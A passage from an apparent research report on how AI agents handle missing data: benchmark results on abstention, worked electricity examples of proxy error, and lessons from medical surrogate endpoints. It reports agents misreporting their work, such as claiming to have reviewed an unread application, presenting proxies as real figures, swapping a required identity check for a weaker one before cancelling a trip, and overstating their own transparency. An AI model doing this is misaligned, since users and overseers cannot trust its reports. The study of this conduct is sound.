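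This rubric gives better proxies higher scores, but it cannot show whether an agent abstains when it should. The lowest score is zero, which is also the score for a reply without a final answer. A fatally bad proxy therefore scores no lower than an abstention, as under right-or-nothing grading.

### Conditions on which the standards can agree

Much of the conflict disappears if proxies are separated from *equivalent* fallbacks, which yield the same entity, concept, period, unit and scope. If Harlow published its worldwide research spending and its spending outside Germany, an agent could subtract the second from the first to get the exact German figure, so the result would not be a proxy. *Hell or High Water* guarantees that an equivalent route exists and rewards only agents that reach the same answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* also accepts equivalent routes. If the tool for forwarding email is broken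 but the agent can read the message and send it again, Liu and colleagues expect it to do that. Their rule against workarounds applies to tasks designed to have no equivalent route.

An agent without an equivalent route may offer a non-equivalent figure if it discloses what it used instead. Liu and colleagues tell their grader that an agent can abstain from part of a task and complete the safe parts while flagging the problem. "I could not find a figure for Germany, but the worldwide total is €48 million" would probably pass, whereas the same number presented as the German figure would not. Google's agent must also document its substitutions in best-effort mode.

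Whether an agent should give even a disclosed proxy depends on the stakes, because users can overlook a caveat or copy a number into a spreadsheet without it. Suppose a disclosed proxy gains 0.3 points when the user reads the caveat and loses 3 when the user misses it. It does more harm than good if more than one user in eleven misses the caveat (the break-even point, where 0.3 × 10/11 = 3 × 1/11). If the loss is only 1 point, the threshold is nearly one in four. An agent can freely offer a rough substitute for a background figure in a first draft, but it should abstain when asked for the load limit of a lift unless the substitute is clearly safe to use.

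A user or an organisation can also state which policy the agent should follow. The best-effort instruction does this for Google's agent, and Liu and colleagues describe their rules as defaults that real deployments may replace with explicit policies.

Even then, some disagreement would remain, because experts do not always agree on what counts as equally good. Slonim and colleagues asked three experts to rate 69 attempts by the agents. The experts' agreement was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and the automatic grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. For one question about water quality, two experts had planned to measure cloudiness from satellite images, while the third expected measurements taken at the water intakes. The researchers could not merge these plans, so they accepted both. An agent that used the satellite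 images should say so, since one of the three experts would have wanted a different measurement.

### Whether models recognise an unanswerable question

The scoring rule assumes that a model has some idea of its chance of being right. A model that doesn't notice a missing figure needs a different remedy from one that notices and answers anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Yi Liu, Xiangyu Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the second kind of failure in five small open models that reason step by step. They used maths problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact.

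The models had instructions not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but abstention rates on the main set of unanswerable problems ranged from 17 per cent for the weakest model to 54 per cent for the strongest. Some failures were invented answers, including one calculated with a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In others, the model kept returning to the missing information and ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

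The researchers then interrupted the models during their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could correctly abstain when interrupted. The same was true of a notable share of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. When asked to explain why a problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but this is weaker evidence that they had recognized the problem as unanswerable, because the researchers had already told them it was.

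Yi Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as *probes*, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only a model's internal activity. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right over 80 per cent of the time. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. When the researchers used the probes to decide when to encourage abstention, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17 to 61 per cent and the strongest model's from 54 to 78 per cent. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two percentage points for both models.

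"Knowingly" is still too strong a word for these errors. At the interruptions, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in the cases where they failed to abstain than in those where they succeeded. They seem to have had evidence that the problem was unanswerable but not enough confidence to abstain. In terms of the scoring rule, they may have overestimated p rather than guessed despite knowing it was low.

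In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested whether changing a model's internal activity changes how often it abstains. They compared activity on pairs of near-identical questions, where only one question in each pair called for abstention. One pair asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that distinguishes the 2006 version from others. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of question gave them a "direction". Adding it to a small Qwen model's activity made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less.

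The experiment found such directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model could not know, and harmful requests. Each direction also affected abstention in the other two categories, and adding one made the model refuse some answerable questions. This shows that abstention has an internal control, at least in small models, but it does not show that a model that answers wrongly has recognised that information is missing.

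Neither study involved tools, which limits how far their findings apply to proxy substitution. A model can tell from a maths problem itself that a fact is missing, but an agent adding up a shortened list of sales records may have no sign that rows are missing. The findings are more relevant when the gap is visible, as when the user asked about Germany and the total is labelled "worldwide".

Agents with tools may be slow to conclude that a figure is unavailable. In early runs with only web search, maps and offline code, Slonim and colleagues found that Gemini tended to act as though some combination of its tools could answer any question. When the data were not on the open web, it kept rewording its searches until the researchers limited it to 25 per question.

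## How often agents abstain or substitute in tests

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure what agents do when something they need is missing. Some models always stopped in certain kinds of task, while one model carried on in 99 per cent of cases in another kind. Some of the failures to stop are proxy substitutions, but none of the benchmarks counts those separately, so the failure rates are at most an upper limit on how often the tested agents passed off a proxy as the real thing.

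### Tasks in matched pairs

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu and colleagues pair each task that an agent should complete with one on which it should abstain. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If the benchmark contained only impossible tasks, an agent that refused everything would get full marks. An agent that acts at random with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 per cent.

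The benchmark has 263 pairs, set in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools between them. Liu and colleagues used language models to write the tasks and the environments, starting from instructions in eight older benchmarks. Three people then checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94 per cent of them well designed. (AbstentionBench, a predecessor from 2025, also tests abstention but gives models no tools.)

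The researchers ran 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, once on every task. On average, models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1 per cent of those on which they should have abstained. Paired scores averaged 45.7 per cent and ranged from 33.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.1 points of the top score. It passed 79.0 per cent of the tasks that called for abstention and 76.5 per cent of the others, and was the only model to do better on the abstention tasks than on the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.4 per cent of the abstention tasks and 90.5 per cent of the others.

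Liu and colleagues tested models on pairs of tasks, each with a possible and an impossible version. Within each model, the correlation between completing the possible version and abstaining on the impossible one averaged −0.10. Models were therefore, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the impossible version of a task they could otherwise complete.

### What counts as a pass

About half of the pairs (132) ask only for information, such as a report or an analysis, and these are the closest to a request for a figure. Models abstained on 61.8 per cent of the versions where they should have. A judge model, GPT-5.4, classified each reply as an abstention or not from its text, without the log of tool calls. The results therefore don't separate proxies from recalled or invented numbers, and all three counted as failures to abstain.

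The judge didn't check whether answers were correct either. Liu and colleagues say they score only the decision to act or abstain. An agent that gave a wrong figure to an answerable question could therefore pass, so the 80.6 per cent is not a rate of correct answers.

Across all the tasks that called for abstention, agents abstained properly in 59.9 per cent of runs. (The 59.1 per cent above gives each category equal weight.) In 17.8 per cent, nearly half of the failures, they took no harmful action but never told the user that they had stopped or why. These runs were more like unfinished work than a confident wrong answer. In 19.7 per cent, agents took the action without saying that anything was wrong, and in the remaining 2.6 per cent they took it and then claimed to have abstained.

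### Missing tools and broken tools

Two of the benchmark's eight categories resemble cases where a requested figure is unavailable. One, "insufficient tools", covers the tasks already mentioned that no combination of the available tools can complete. In the other, "tool failure", a tool the task needs always returns an error.

The table shows results for eight of the models, in per cent. The "abstained" columns give the share of pairs in which the model abstained on the unsolvable version, counting only pairs in which it passed the solvable one.

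| Model | Insufficient tools: paired score | Insufficient tools: abstained | Tool failure: paired score | Tool failure: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 | 100.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 66.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8 | 85.7 | 62.3 | 100.0 |
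| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9 | 52.4 | 62.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 47.5 | 62.3 | 81.0 |
| Mean of all 17 models | 67 | 78 | 56 | 76 |

Insufficient tools was the easiest of the eight categories. The hardest was conflicting evidence, in which two sources disagree and the agent should ask which to trust. The mean paired score there was 28 per cent. Agents seem to notice a missing tool more easily than unsound data. This fits Kaynar and colleagues' finding that truncated data led to more wrong answers than denied permission.

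A model that abstains correctly can still get a low paired score if it fails the solvable tasks. On tool failure, GPT-5 abstained every time it had passed the solvable version, but it scored only 62.3 per cent because it failed the solvable version in the other pairs. The "abstained" columns therefore better measure how often a capable agent stops. On average, agents failed to stop in about a quarter of cases in both categories.

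The ranking of models is much less certain because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each task once. When Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with two of the models, many individual results changed, although the overall paired scores moved by about three points at most. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the two categories is probably too large to be noise, but a gap of a few points between models is little evidence of a real difference.

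### Three cases of substitution

The clearest substitution that Liu and colleagues describe is in the campus financial-aid case, where GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash reported on an application they had not read. Gemini 3 Flash had instead called a tool that checks only whether exemption data are consistent, but it wrote that, "upon reviewing the application details", it had found no sign of a payment schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to substitute.

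Some of those five models behaved differently in another task. The user wanted to cancel a trip only if a check of the traveller's identity succeeded, but the tool for that check always failed. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the user's account, treated this as verification and cancelled the trip. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without any verification. Opus replaced the required check with a related one, as an agent might replace a missing figure with a related figure.

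A third case involved a check that was too narrow. The user asked for a report comparing heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records, and the location data placed the user at two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. None of the models declined to report the findings as verified. Some called a verification tool that compared only the times of the records, then expressed full confidence in the data. Others said the user was probably travelling, which was plausible, but they had no evidence for it and did not flag the jump as a concern.

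These are among 25 cases that the researchers chose to illustrate different kinds of failure. They show that capable models sometimes substitute proxies, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Agents often received evidence of a problem and did not act on it. In three of the categories, including tool failure, the problem becomes visible only in a tool's output. Liu and colleagues identified the first output that revealed the problem in each run. In 74 per cent of the failures, the agent received that output and continued anyway. In 23 per cent it never reached that output, and in 3 per cent it acted before the problem could have been visible.

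The researchers conclude that these are mostly failures of compliance, not awareness. But the logs show only that the evidence reached the models, not that the models understood it. In one case GPT-5.4 clearly did understand, because it wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway. In others, such as the location data, the models may have missed the problem.

The models also differed in how thoroughly they searched. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the GPT-5 models reached the revealing output in at least 96.9 per cent of runs. The other models missed it in 8 to 20 per cent of runs, so some of their failures came from stopping too early.

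### Judgement and willingness to act

An agent can abstain more often because it is better at spotting impossible tasks or because it is quicker to refuse any task. Liu and colleagues separate these causes using signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. It compares how often the agent abstains when it should with how often it abstains when it should not. The larger the gap, the higher the agent's *discrimination* (d′). A second measure, the *criterion* (c), is zero for an agent with no bias towards acting or abstaining and positive for one biased towards acting.

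Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 44 per cent of the tasks where it should have, compared with 79 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the gap came from Gemini's greater willingness to act, since the two models had fairly similar discrimination (d′ of 1.49 and 1.73) but very different criteria (c of 0.85 and 0.01). The expected rate of correct abstention is the share of a standard normal curve below d′/2 − c. If Gemini 3 Flash had the same criterion as Opus, its expected rate would be about 77 per cent, but it would also abstain on about 23 per cent of the tasks it should complete, up from 5.4 per cent.

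A newer model may abstain less often than its predecessor even if its judgement is as good or better. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion from 0.13 to 0.47, so the newer model was better at telling the two kinds of task apart but also more inclined to act on both. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, discrimination hardly changed, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76.

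### Removing the tools that a task depends on

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made impossible tasks by removing tools from solvable ones. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks, in which each task comes with a fixed set of tools. If every successful run of a task used a particular tool, they treated that tool as critical and removed it. This produced 1,036 supposedly impossible tasks from an original 2,327.

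A task may still be possible without a tool that three models all used, so two people independently checked 283 of the tasks for any remaining tool that could do the job. After discussing their disagreements, they confirmed 94.7 per cent of the tasks as impossible. Eight of the 15 they rejected still had an equivalent tool. In one of these, the researchers had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two other rejected tasks, the user's message already contained the value that the missing tool would have looked up.

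Before starting, each agent had to judge whether the task was possible with the tools provided and, if it wasn't, reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The agents also had instructions not to fall back on their own knowledge or try workarounds with unrelated tools. Most deployed agents probably receive no such instructions, so they may carry on with impossible tasks more often than the agents in this test.

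Even with the warning, the nine models wrongly continued on 49.4 per cent of the tasks on average. The table gives each model's rate when it worked alone and, for four models, when it only planned the work and another model carried it out. The last column gives the share of the original, solvable tasks that each model completed alone. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four source benchmarks.

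| Model | Wrongly continued, alone | Wrongly continued, as planner | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5 | 12.6 to 17.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3 | 15.8 to 19.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | not tested | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9 | not tested | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6 | 7.3 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4 | not tested | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8 | 2.6 to 4.1 | 58.0 |
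| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1 | not tested | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9 | not tested | 57.9 |

The kind of task made a large difference. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued working on 99.1 per cent of the impossible tasks, compared with 29.4 per cent on a benchmark of function calls. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long chains of dependent steps make it harder for an agent to notice that one step has become impossible.

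GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most often on the impossible tasks but also completed the fewest solvable ones. They may have stopped on some tasks they could have done, but the published success rates don't show whether this happened because they count needless stops together with failed attempts.

The same problem affects the results for planners. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8 per cent of tasks when working alone, but on as few as 2.6 per cent as a planner. Cheng and colleagues think that listing the required steps in advance exposes the missing tool. This is plausible, but they tested the paired models only on impossible tasks, where a planner that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Their check also suggests that about 5 per cent of the tasks were still solvable, so a system that continued on only 2.6 per cent probably rejected some of those.

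### What "continuing" can mean

Some of the replies that Cheng and colleagues counted as continuing on an impossible task may have been honest. They counted a run as stopped only if the reply contained "STOP" or an equivalent statement that a necessary tool was unavailable. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-397B sometimes suggested outside services that the user could try. The largest Llama 3.1 model often gave partial answers or conditional suggestions without calling a tool. A user might well regard such replies as abstentions or disclosed proxies.

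Many of the other replies probably did not use a proxy from a tool. The researchers manually checked 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task. In 91, the model had given its final answer without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect the models were recalling answers memorised from the public benchmarks.

The paper's counts of correct completions are better read as counts of continuations whose accuracy is unknown. For every model and benchmark, the count equals the number of tasks on which the model continued. GPT-5.5, for example, continued on 13.0 per cent of 300 tasks in one benchmark, which is 39 tasks, and the paper reports 39 correct completions. It is unlikely that every model was right every time it continued when it should have stopped.

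### Missing details in everyday tasks

*AGENTHABIT* covers some newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and sorts their replies into finer categories. Song and colleagues had each of the 18 models attempt every task three times. A judge model found the first missing fact that could change the answer and classified how the agent responded to it. The table illustrates the five categories with an agent planning a trip without knowing whether the user has a car.

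| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | The agent asks about a car and gives no plan until the user replies. |
| Proceeds and asks | The agent gives a plan that needs a car and asks whether the user has one. |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | The agent gives the plan and says that it assumes a car. |
| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | The agent gives the plan without mentioning that it needs a car. |
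| Omits dependent content | The agent lists places to visit but leaves out how to reach them, without saying why. |

Across 14 of the models, agents flagged their assumptions and proceeded in an average of 35.5 per cent of cases with missing information. The other 64.5 per cent includes agents that asked the user and agents that left something out, so it is not a rate of concealment. Most GPT and Claude models, except the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models often filled in missing information without asking the user or saying they had done so.

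Asking a model whether it would disclose a substitution is a poor way to find out, because models described themselves as more open than they were. When Song and colleagues gave the same 14 models a multiple-choice question about how they usually handle missing information, the models chose making assumptions and flagging them in 62.1 per cent of answers. The gap between stated and actual behaviour was wider for requests with conflicting requirements. The models always said they explain the conflict and offer an alternative, but they did so in only 42.8 per cent of the relevant cases.

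The category of flagged assumptions explicitly includes proxies, along with placeholders and general statements of uncertainty. The unflagged category covers any unsupported value or condition that the agent treats as fact, so it would include both an invented price and a real price from the wrong year. The missing fact is also often something about the user, which the agent could learn by asking. Asking rarely helps with a figure like Harlow's German research spending, because the user doesn't have it either.

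In a check covering all 23 behaviours that *AGENTHABIT* measures, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 83.5 per cent of cases. This is good enough to show broad differences between model families, but small differences in a single category could be due to errors by the judge.

### Why there is no separate rate for proxies

The three benchmarks would each place the possible replies about Harlow in different categories, but all of them combine undisclosed proxies with other errors.

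| Reply when the German figure is missing | *AGENTABSTAIN* | Cheng and colleagues | *AGENTHABIT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the figure is unavailable | abstained | stopped | depends on whether the agent also asks or goes on |
| Gives the worldwide total and labels it | depends on the judge | probably continued | flagged assumption |
| Gives the worldwide total as the German figure | failed to abstain | continued | unflagged assumption |
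| Gives a remembered figure as fact | failed to abstain | continued | unflagged assumption |
| Invents a figure | failed to abstain | continued | unflagged assumption |
| Leaves the figure out without comment | failed to abstain | continued | omitted content |

Combining these rates with others, such as the one Kaynar and colleagues measured for agents given faulty tools, would not give a meaningful overall rate, because each study uses its own tasks, instructions and definition of failure.

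A benchmark could isolate the choice of a proxy by adapting the paired design of Liu and colleagues. The tools would return both Harlow's German research spending and its worldwide total in one version of each task, and only the total in the other. A grader with access to the tool log could record whether the agent abstained, gave the total and labelled it correctly, presented the total as the German figure, or gave a number from elsewhere. The first version would show whether the agent could pick the right figure when both were available, which would separate substitution from choosing the wrong source.

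Such a test would also need to include current models. *AGENTABSTAIN* and the study by Cheng and colleagues include no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5, and the newest models in the study by Song and colleagues are GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. None of the three tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both models responded well to a visible gap in the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, but those tests did not cover cases where the missing item cannot be found at all.

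## Why a proxy-based figure can look coherent and be wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent how much electricity the average household in a town used last year. The agent's tools return the total electricity sold in the town, 600 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and the number of households, 80,000. The agent divides the first figure by the second and reports 7,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per household (1 GWh is a million kWh). But the 600 GWh includes sales to shops, offices and factories. Households bought only 280 GWh, a figure none of the tools can supply, so the correct answer is 3,500 kWh.

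The town is invented, but household usage is a standard measure. In its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines it as residential sales per customer.

### An error that depends on a missing ratio

Let Q be the requested quantity, P the proxy and k the factor by which the agent converts one into the other. The agent's estimate is kP, and its relative error is

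kP/Q − 1.

In the example, Q is 3,500 kWh per household, P is 600 GWh and k is 1/80,000. The estimate kP is 7,500 kWh, so the error is 7,500/3,500 − 1, or +114 per cent.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P turns the error into k/(Q/P) − 1, which is zero only if k equals Q/P. The agent knows k and P but can't calculate Q/P without the missing figure, Q. Here the number of households cancels out, and the error depends only on the share of electricity that households bought.

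| Households' share of sales (%) | True average (kWh) | Error in the agent's 7,500 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,500 | 0% |
| 80 | 6,000 | +25% |
| 60 | 4,500 | +67% |
| 46.7 (the town) | 3,500 | +114% |
| 30 | 2,250 | +233% |

Every row is consistent with sales of 600 GWh and 80,000 households. A check that uses only those two numbers, however careful, therefore cannot distinguish a town where 7,500 kWh is exactly right from one where it is more than three times too high.

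The data do set a limit. Households cannot have bought more than the whole 600 GWh, so their average purchases were at most 7,500 kWh, and an agent could truthfully report that. (Their consumption could be higher. In *How much electricity does an American home use?*, EIA notes that homes with solar panels may use more than they buy.)

The formula also covers simpler substitutions. An agent that gives Harlow's worldwide research spending as the German figure uses k = 1, and one that scales it by the German share of research staff uses k = 0.3. Neither value of k comes from data on German spending.

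### Changes over time

Now suppose the user asks whether household use is rising. The agent finds that total sales were 570 GWh the year before, with the same number of households.

| | Year before | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales (GWh) | 570 | 600 | +5.3% |
| Agent's average (kWh) | 7,125 | 7,500 | +5.3% |
| Sales to households (GWh) | 285 | 280 | −1.8% |
| True average (kWh) | 3,562.5 | 3,500 | −1.8% |

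The agent uses growth in total sales to report that household use rose by 5.3 per cent, when it actually fell by 1.8 per cent. Household use equals total sales multiplied by households' share of sales. Total sales grew by a factor of 1.053, but households' share dropped from 50 to 46.7 per cent, a factor of 0.933, and 1.053 × 0.933 is 0.982. A drop in share to 47.5 per cent would have cancelled the growth in total sales, and any larger drop would have made household use fall.

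If households' share had stayed at 50 per cent, they would have bought 300 GWh. The true average would have risen 5.3 per cent, from 3,562.5 to 3,750 kWh, so the agent's growth rate would have been right. But its figure of 7,500 kWh would still have been double the true average.

Government statisticians estimate quarterly economic output from partial data. For manufacturing, they may have full figures only once a year but an index of industrial production every quarter. The IMF's *Benchmarking and Reconciliation*, a chapter of its manual on quarterly accounts, tells them to track the ratio of the annual figure to the indicator's total for the same year. If the ratio is constant, the two series grow at the same rate, and multiplying the indicator by the ratio corrects its level. If the ratio changes, the series are growing at different rates. Unlike the agent, the statisticians have past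 values of both series, so they can check whether the ratio has stayed constant.

In an older EIA forecast, US electricity sales to all customers rose from 4,060 billion kWh in 2025 to 4,104 billion in 2026, while use per residential customer fell by 1.0 per cent, from 10,619 to 10,513 kWh. An agent that divided total sales by the number of residential customers would have reported a rise of about 0.3 per cent, even though that number was also growing. This divergence is likely when non-residential customers drive demand. BIC Magazine's *After more than a decade of little change* attributes much of the recent and forecast US growth to industry and to commercial customers, including data centres.

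### Why the wrong figure still looks right

The 7,500 kWh figure would pass several checks. The sales total and the household count both come from real sources. The division is correct, and multiplying the answer by 80,000 gives the published 600 GWh. The unit is also right, because dividing either total sales or sales to households by a number of households gives kilowatt-hours per household.

The size of the wrong number could even make it more believable. If the town were in the United States, a careful user might compare the number with state averages, which EIA puts at between 6,178 kWh in Hawaii and 14,774 kWh in Louisiana for 2022. The wrong answer falls inside that range, while the true figure of 3,500 kWh is far below it. Towns vary more than states, so the true figure is possible, but an automatic check that used this range would accept the error and reject the correct figure. The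 check would catch only gross mistakes, such as an average of 75,000 kWh if a smelter had pushed the town's total sales to 6,000 GWh.

Running the agent again may not help either. If it chooses total sales in all ten runs, it reports 7,500 kWh each time, and the agreement shows only that the agent chooses consistently. Averaging removes errors that differ from run to run, but this error is the same in every run.

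Statisticians encounter the same problem when they collect more data on a proxy. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, simulated estimates from an only partly corrected proxy. As the samples grew, the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong number and so became less likely to contain the true value.

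### Correlation is not enough

An agent might defend its choice by pointing out that towns with high total sales usually have high household sales too. Medical researchers have long dealt with this kind of argument. Trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because survival and other outcomes that matter to patients take too long to observe. Researchers then have to ask whether a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves those outcomes.

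A treatment can improve a surrogate, or proxy, measure while worsening the outcome it stands in for. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but increased the risk of sudden death. In osteoporosis, fluoride made bones denser, yet patients had more fractures. In the general pattern, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is on average good for the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) emphasizes that a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule this out. Knowing that the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome does not rule it out either.

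Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish the relation between a surrogate and an outcome in individual patients from the relation between a treatment's effects on each. In some women with breast cancer, drugs given before surgery eliminate all detectable tumour. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those women had later relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the other women. Yet a treatment's effect on the share of women with this response explained only 3 per cent of the variation between trials in its effect on later events. In 8 trials of treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer, effects on another surrogate, disease-free survival, explained 85 per cent of the variation in effects on overall survival.

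Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate that correlates well with survival among patients may not predict a treatment's effect on survival. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they receive. A treatment may affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, such as through toxic side effects. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively after seeing a poor result on the surrogate, which narrows the difference in survival.

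Similarly, in the electricity example, households and other customers both buy more power in larger towns, so the two totals correlate across towns. But that correlation may not hold within one town when a data centre opens.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions under which a positive effect on a surrogate guarantees a positive effect on the outcome. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate at any point of its distribution, and among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. Only the second condition can be checked without outcome data, so inferring even the direction of an effect from a proxy requires some knowledge of the quantity it replaces.

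### When a proxy estimate is warranted

An agent still has good grounds for a proxy-based estimate if it knows a suitable conversion ratio, someone has tested the method where both quantities are known, there is evidence that the relation holds in the present case, and the answer includes an error range.

#### A known ratio

If the town's utility also publishes households' share of sales, 46.7 per cent, the agent can multiply 7,500 by 0.467 and get the right answer, which is no longer a proxy. More often the agent will find an approximate ratio, such as the 50 per cent from the year before. That gives 3,750 kWh, which is 7 per cent too high instead of 114 per cent. But the old ratio does not correct the growth rate. The agent would still report a rise of 5.3 per cent, because applying the same share to both years assumes the share did not change.

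Some ratios are more reliable than others. The IMF's *Sources for GDP and Its Components* prefers indicators that differ only slightly from the target, for example because they come from a smaller sample. Next are indicators that cover only part of the total, followed by those that measure something related, such as labour as a guide to the output of services. The estimate of Harlow's German spending from staff numbers is in this last group. The chapter advises against indicators linked to the target only by a statistical correlation or a pattern of behaviour, because these links tend to be less stable.

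#### Validation where both quantities are known

Meta often has to make decisions before the outcome it cares about is available. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework and software the company uses to test proxies for such outcomes. The tests have four levels.

| Level | Question | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with known outcomes resemble the whole population? | compare the characteristics of the two groups |
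| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome in individual cases? | measure the average gap |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right overall figure in one setting? | calculate the relative error |
| Domain | Does the relation hold across settings? | predict a setting left out of the analysis |

The relative error in the third row is the absolute value of the formula given above. The software can calculate it because it uses past cases where Meta eventually observed Q. Darmon and colleagues report that matching proxy measurements with Q was often the difficult part, since the two tend to be stored in different data systems and sometimes nobody recorded the proxy in time.

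In one case at Meta, it takes more than 60 days to see which customers have failed to pay, so researchers used a model's immediate prediction of the final result as a proxy. They compared its estimates with the eventual outcomes in 22 past experiments, which gave 27 comparisons. The proxy got the direction of the effect right in 23 of them. Sampling noise could explain the other four, but a user who relied on any one of those results would have been misled. When the researchers predicted each comparison from the others, the average miss was about twice the typical sampling error. Meta now uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps or harms, but waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise estimate of the effect's size.

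The other detailed case shows how validation itself can go wrong. Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, but from a queue that contained far too many suspicious ones. In that sample, 31.9 per cent were scams. After the researchers reweighted it to resemble the whole platform, the estimate was 3.0 per cent. Three candidate proxies had to be rejected because they missed most scams in the reweighted data, although one of them had agreed strongly with the experts in the original sample. A standard correction moved that proxy's estimate only from 13.9 to 10.7 per cent, because it assumed that the sample was representative. (The researchers altered the figures in both cases for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes. They also warn that 3.0 per cent is the best available estimate and not a known truth.)

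An agent could make the same mistake with electricity. Suppose it looks for towns that publish both total and household sales, and mostly finds residential suburbs. Households there may buy 80 per cent of the power, and applying that share to an industrial town would give 6,000 kWh, still 71 per cent too high. The number of towns matters too. With only overall figures for each setting, *proxymate* can run only the tests in its last level, and it marks them as unreliable if there are fewer than five settings.

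#### Evidence that the relation carries over

A ratio that passed every test in the past may no longer apply. Buyse and colleagues report that in ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened appeared to explain 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46 per cent. They point to the growing number of treatments available after the disease worsens, which also affect how long patients live.

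Even surrogates that researchers choose carefully are often only weakly related to the outcome they stand in for. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of surrogates used in cancer trials. The correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or lower for 52 per cent of the surrogates, and at least 0.85 for only 23 per cent.

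Organisations that depend on proxies therefore keep checking them. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes a company that recalculates its proxy every five to six months. The IMF recommends regular reviews. In its example, visitor numbers become a poor proxy for hotel activity if visitors start staying fewer nights or staying with friends. An agent answering a single question has no such routine, but it can look for recent data and for signs of change, such as a large new factory in the town.

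#### A stated error range

The range has to reflect doubt about the ratio as well as noise in the data. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues do this by measuring how far the proxy was from the true figure in past settings. They subtract the average gap from the new estimate and then calculate a 95 per cent interval as

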